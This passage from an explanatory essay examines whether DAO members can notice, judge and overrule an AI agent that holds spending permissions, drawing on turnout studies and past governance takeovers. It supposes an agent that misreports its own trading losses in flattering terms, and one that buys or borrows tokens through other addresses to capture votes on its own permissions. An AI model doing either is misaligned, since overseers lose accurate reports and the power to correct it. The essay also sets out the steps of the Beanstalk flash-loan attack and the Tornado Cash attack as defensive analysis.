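| Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens that voted | 26 DAOs, last five votes in each, 2024 (Feichtinger and colleagues) | 5% on average |
| Share of delegated tokens that voted | The 20 of those DAOs that require delegation | 34% on average |
| Share of all tokens that voted | 50 DAOs, up to 20 recent votes in each, October 2026 (Madhwal and colleagues) | Median 4.3%, mean 9.4% |
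| Voting addresses as a share of registered delegates | The same 50 DAOs | Median 3.2% |

The samples differ, so the table doesn't show whether turnout is rising. It also counts only votes, so it would miss a member who reads a proposal, sees that it is winning easily and doesn't bother to vote. That member might still vote in an emergency.

However, members are at least asked to vote on a proposal. An agent with standing permission to spend money doesn't have to ask anyone, so its mistakes are easier to miss than a bad proposal. A DAO can run the Synthetify attacker's experiment on itself by having the agent make a small, odd payment and timing how long it takes someone to ask about it.

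### Whether they understand

Members who notice a payment still have to judge it, and many voters seem to rely on other people's judgement. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) studied 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from October 2020 to November 2023 on Snapshot, the leading off-chain voting site for DAOs. By default, Snapshot shows who wrote a proposal, how each person has voted and the running tally.

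For each option on a ballot, they recorded whether it was listed first, whether it meant approval and whether the proposal's author voted for it. They then estimated how each feature related to the option's share of the voting power, controlling for the other features and for lasting differences between DAOs. An option that the proposal's author voted for received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than an otherwise similar one. The advantage was 27.1 points for an option that meant approval and 7.7 points for one listed first rather than second.

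Some of the author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing the author's votes cut the advantage from 45.6 points to 29.7, so about two-thirds of it came from other voters. In proposals with at least ten voters, the author cast the first recorded vote 54% of the time, so authors often weren't just joining a side that was already winning.

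One explanation is that voters who haven't studied a proposal follow the person who wrote it. The advantage was only 27 to 33 points in the largest financial protocols, where voters have more reason to study proposals. But the study is observational, and Balietti and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. Proposal writers may have learned from earlier discussions what others wanted, and unpopular proposals often never reach a ballot.

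Either way, a lopsided result is weak evidence that members examined a proposal. This includes Aave members' unanimous vote to approve automated changes to their settings. An agent that writes proposals and votes for its preferred option might have the same advantage as a human author, though the study doesn't show whether people defer to a machine as they do to a person.

Balietti and colleagues suggest showing the proposal author's votes separately, shuffling the options and, where voters tend to follow each other, hiding the tally until voting ends. These changes take little effort, and a DAO that lets an agent write proposals has a particular reason to adopt them.

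### When the machine reports on itself

Suppose the model that trades for a DAO also writes the weekly report that members read. It loses $40,000 by trading on an exchange with bad prices, then reports that it "rebalanced the treasury in difficult conditions". The sentence isn't false, but members who read nothing else would probably renew the model's permission to trade. This can happen without the model hiding anything, because if it misread the prices when it traded, it may misread them again when it writes the report.

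There is little evidence on how much DAO members rely on such reports. Capponi and colleagues present their experimental voter's written justifications as making its decisions easier to check. But no member used them to decide a live vote, so the study can't show whether they help people find errors or just make the recommendations more persuasive.

From 30 April to 19 August 2021, a fault in Tally, a widely used voting site, caused votes against a proposal to be recorded as votes in favour. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that people missed the error because the site didn't show the underlying transaction in a form they could easily read. The researchers found no evidence that the error significantly affected any result.

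Those voters knew what they had meant to say and still didn't notice the software's error. A member who reads a model's summary of an unfamiliar trade is much less likely to spot a mistake. The comparison is limited, though, because a display fault isn't the same as a misleading report.

Members need an account of the agent's actions that the agent didn't write. Uniswap's *Governance Process*, updated in April 2026, tells proposers to check a tool called Seatbelt, which simulates a proposal and lists the changes it would make on the blockchain. A DAO could produce a similar list of its agent's transactions from the ledger and put it above the model's summary. The list would show that $40,000 had gone missing, but members would still have to judge whether the trade was a reasonable risk.

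### Whether they can gather the votes

Voting power in most DAOs is so concentrated that an emergency vote may need very few people. Madhwal and colleagues found that two delegates were enough to hold half the delegated votes in the median DAO. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) gives the number as 13 for Compound, a lending protocol, and 16 for Uniswap.

When a few people hold most of the voting power, they can overrule an AI agent more easily, provided they are honest and available to act. But they may also be the people who built it. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that in 7.54% of them, contributors such as developers and project owners had enough voting power on average to decide votes alone.

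In 11 of the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues examined, the quorum, or minimum turnout, was higher than all the voting power that holders had delegated, so no proposal could pass until they delegated more. If one of these DAOs had given an agent a permanent permission that only a vote could remove, its members could not have removed that permission in the meantime.

Someone else may also gather enough votes to take control first. In February 2022, a member of Build Finance, a DAO that funded new ventures, accumulated enough of its BUILD tokens to control its votes. The member's first proposal to take over the power to issue new tokens failed, but the second passed. The member then sold off the DAO's holdings, created more than a billion new tokens and made about 160 ether, worth roughly $470,000. The other members had no power left to stop this.

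Two months later, another attacker bought control of Beanstalk, a stablecoin protocol, for a few seconds. An emergency function let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately once it was 24 hours old, and newly acquired tokens could vote at once. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker submitted a proposal described as a donation to Ukraine and waited a day.
2. The attacker took a flash loan of about $1 billion. This kind of loan needs no collateral, because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction or the whole transaction fails.
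3. In that transaction, the attacker turned the loan into tokens with votes, approved the proposal, took the protocol's money and repaid the lender.

Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage from the Beanstalk attack at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The 24-hour wait did little to help members. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), they couldn't inspect the proposal's code in that time because the attacker didn't put it on the blockchain until the final transaction. Beanstalk later added a multisig so that people would have to approve the result of a vote before it could move money.

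An attacker took over Tornado Cash's DAO on 20 May 2023 by buying some of its TORN voting tokens and deceiving its members. The attacker submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the members had already accepted, and they approved it without realising that its code could erase itself. The attacker then erased the approved code and replaced it with code that allowed TORN tokens to be withdrawn. Ethereum's 2024 change to the erasing instruction should have closed this route, but a proposal's description can still differ from its code. The takeover did not affect the mixer's pool contracts, which cannot be changed.

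In all three cases, whoever won one vote could use the members' powers. An AI agent with a wallet could buy or borrow tokens as these attackers did. Flash loans suit software better than people, because the borrower must take out, use and repay the loan in one transaction. A DAO can bar its agent's address from votes about the agent, but the agent could buy tokens through another address. If members can raise the agent's spending cap by vote, anyone who captures the vote can raise it too.

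Honest members sometimes fail to assemble a majority even when they know about an attack. In November 2023, the second attacker in a week tried to seize the treasury of Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned portfolio manager, and members couldn't raise enough votes to stop it. The members' only leverage was an earlier proposal to lock the money away from everybody forever. The attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on that proposal. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000.

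### Whether they can act in time

Uniswap needs at least 11 days to pass and carry out a binding decision. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets longer periods, especially for decisions that change the chain itself.

| Decision | Wait before voting | Voting | Wait afterwards | Total | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 2 days | 7 days | 2 days | 11 days | 40 million UNI in favour |
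| Arbitrum, treasury | 3 days | 14 days | 3 days | 20 days | 40% of delegated tokens, but at least 100 million and at most 300 million ARB |
| Arbitrum, changes to the chain | 3 days | 14 days | About 18 days | About 35 days | Half of delegated tokens, but at least 150 million and at most 450 million ARB |

These totals leave out the discussions and informal polls that normally come first. With them, a Uniswap proposal takes at least 23 days, and an Arbitrum proposal usually takes two weeks longer than the table shows. *The ArbitrumDAO's Procedures* allows someone with an urgent proposal to skip the guidelines and go straight to a vote, but the vote still takes two weeks. A thief who controlled an agent with a $50,000 daily cap could take about $1 million in 20 days.

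In September 2021, a bug in an upgrade that Compound's members had approved gave some users too many of the protocol's COMP tokens. The repair had to go through the same voting process as the upgrade. Madhwal and colleagues note that even an emergency power to pause a contract doesn't necessarily undo what has already happened.

A long voting period also doesn't help if the decisive votes come at the end. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a hostile vote at Compound in July 2024. Members had already defeated two similar proposals, and fewer of them voted against the third. People on the forum estimated that the attackers held about 325,000 tokens, but the attackers had more than 680,000. They had bought most of these through exchanges and borrowed the rest from Compound itself. About 82% of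 the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

Only four of the 48 DAOs in that study had rules against last-minute voting. Some extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches quorum late, as does Arbitrum, which the study didn't cover. Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Such rules are particularly useful against software, which can reliably wait until the last minute to vote.

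Even with full turnout, a DAO couldn't have voted in time to prevent the Aave liquidations. Votes are better suited to changing an agent's mandate after an incident than to stopping it.

### What the remedies cost

DAOs have tried several ways to make up for absent or slow voters, most of which give more power to a smaller or different group.

| Remedy | What it mainly improves | Who gains power |
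|---|---|---|
| Paid delegates | Noticing and understanding | A small group of regular voters |
| Elected security council | Speed | The council's members |
| Dual governance | Time to object and leave | The protocol's users, including small minorities |
| Delay with a right to withdraw | Protection for people who disagree | Nobody, but every decision takes longer |

**Paid delegates** have time to read proposals and check what an agent has been doing. Madhwal and colleagues warn that a badly designed payment scheme may protect incumbents or reward whatever is easy to count. For example, a delegate paid for each vote has an obvious reason to let a language model vote, and the agent would then be supervised by another AI instead of a person.

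Delegates may also be cheaper to bribe than token holders. They vote with tokens they mostly don't own, so they lose little if an attack ruins the price. But Feichtinger and colleagues note that many delegates are publicly known, so taking a bribe puts their reputation at risk and may expose them to criminal charges. According to Lido's *Governance Stack*, Lido's token holders can override their delegate by voting directly, or take back their votes at any time. This preserves the members' authority if they notice what the delegate is doing.

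**Security councils** are committees that can act without waiting for a vote. Pahari and colleagues examined ten past attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. In each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At the lending protocol Venus, the party with the veto cancelled a proposal to seize the treasury even though a majority of votes supported it. Yuan Finance also had a veto, but nobody used it and the attack succeeded.

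Councils' powers differ greatly. ENS DAO created its council because turnout was low compared with the size of the treasury. Any four of its eight members can cancel a malicious proposal, but their mandate goes no further, so it wouldn't cover an agent misusing a permission it already has. Arbitrum's council has far broader emergency powers, which it used to freeze stolen ether, but it can't act if four of its twelve members refuse or can't be reached.

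Arbitrum DAO elects half of its council every 12 months, and votes lose weight during the last two weeks of the election, which discourages last-minute voting. But the Arbitrum Foundation vets the candidates and removes any who fail its compliance checks. DAO members can dismiss a council member early only if votes in favour and abstentions make up at least 10% of eligible tokens and five-sixths of all votes support removal. In 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues found that, on average, less than 1% of all ARB tokens were used to vote on recent proposals. DAO members who dislike what the council has done may therefore have to wait for an election.

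How much decentralisation a DAO gives up depends mostly on how broad the council's powers are. A DAO that only wants protection from its agent could give its council just a guardian's power to pause, and let members decide what happens next. Aave handled a security flaw in November 2023 in much the same way. People with delegated emergency powers paused the affected markets, and members then decided by vote how to reopen them.

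**Dual governance** gives a veto to people who use a protocol but don't run it. At Lido, holders of the LDO token make the decisions, while users who stake ether hold a different token, stETH. These users could lose their ether through a harmful decision they had no vote on. Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance* reported on the June vote to adopt the system, which is now in force.

A change to the protocol normally waits three days after LDO holders approve it. If stETH holders lock up 1% of all stETH in protest, Lido blocks the change for 5 to 45 days. At 10%, as Lido's *Dual Governance 101* explains, the protest becomes a "rage quit", and decisions can't take effect while the protesters withdraw their ether.

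Withdrawing can be slow, because it depends on how quickly Ethereum lets validators leave. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* adds that users who had already requested a withdrawal and used their claim to support the protest must wait a further 60 to 180 days after a rage quit.

This spreads power more widely than a council does, since it gives a say to people who had none. It also lets holders of 1% of stETH delay a useful change as easily as a harmful one, and a single large investor might have that much. The veto applies only to decisions that pass through the delay. If LDO holders gave an agent permission to act immediately, stETH holders could object to the permission before it took effect, but not to the agent's individual actions under it.

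**A right to withdraw** needs only a delay between a decision and its execution. Arbitrum delays changes to the chain so that users who object can move their money out first. Of the 24 DAOs with on-chain voting that Pahari and colleagues studied, nine had no such delay, and the others allowed one to three days. This remedy takes no power away from voters, so it reduces decentralisation the least. But the delay also holds up urgent repairs, and it helps only users who are paying attention.

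It also protects depositors much better than members. Someone with ether in a lending protocol can withdraw it, while a member who objects to how an agent is spending the treasury can usually only sell their tokens. The price may already have fallen, and the buyer may be the person gathering votes. DigixDAO's members avoided this by voting to dissolve the DAO and share out its ether, which was worth more than all their tokens. But that required a majority, so it would not have helped a minority who wanted to leave.
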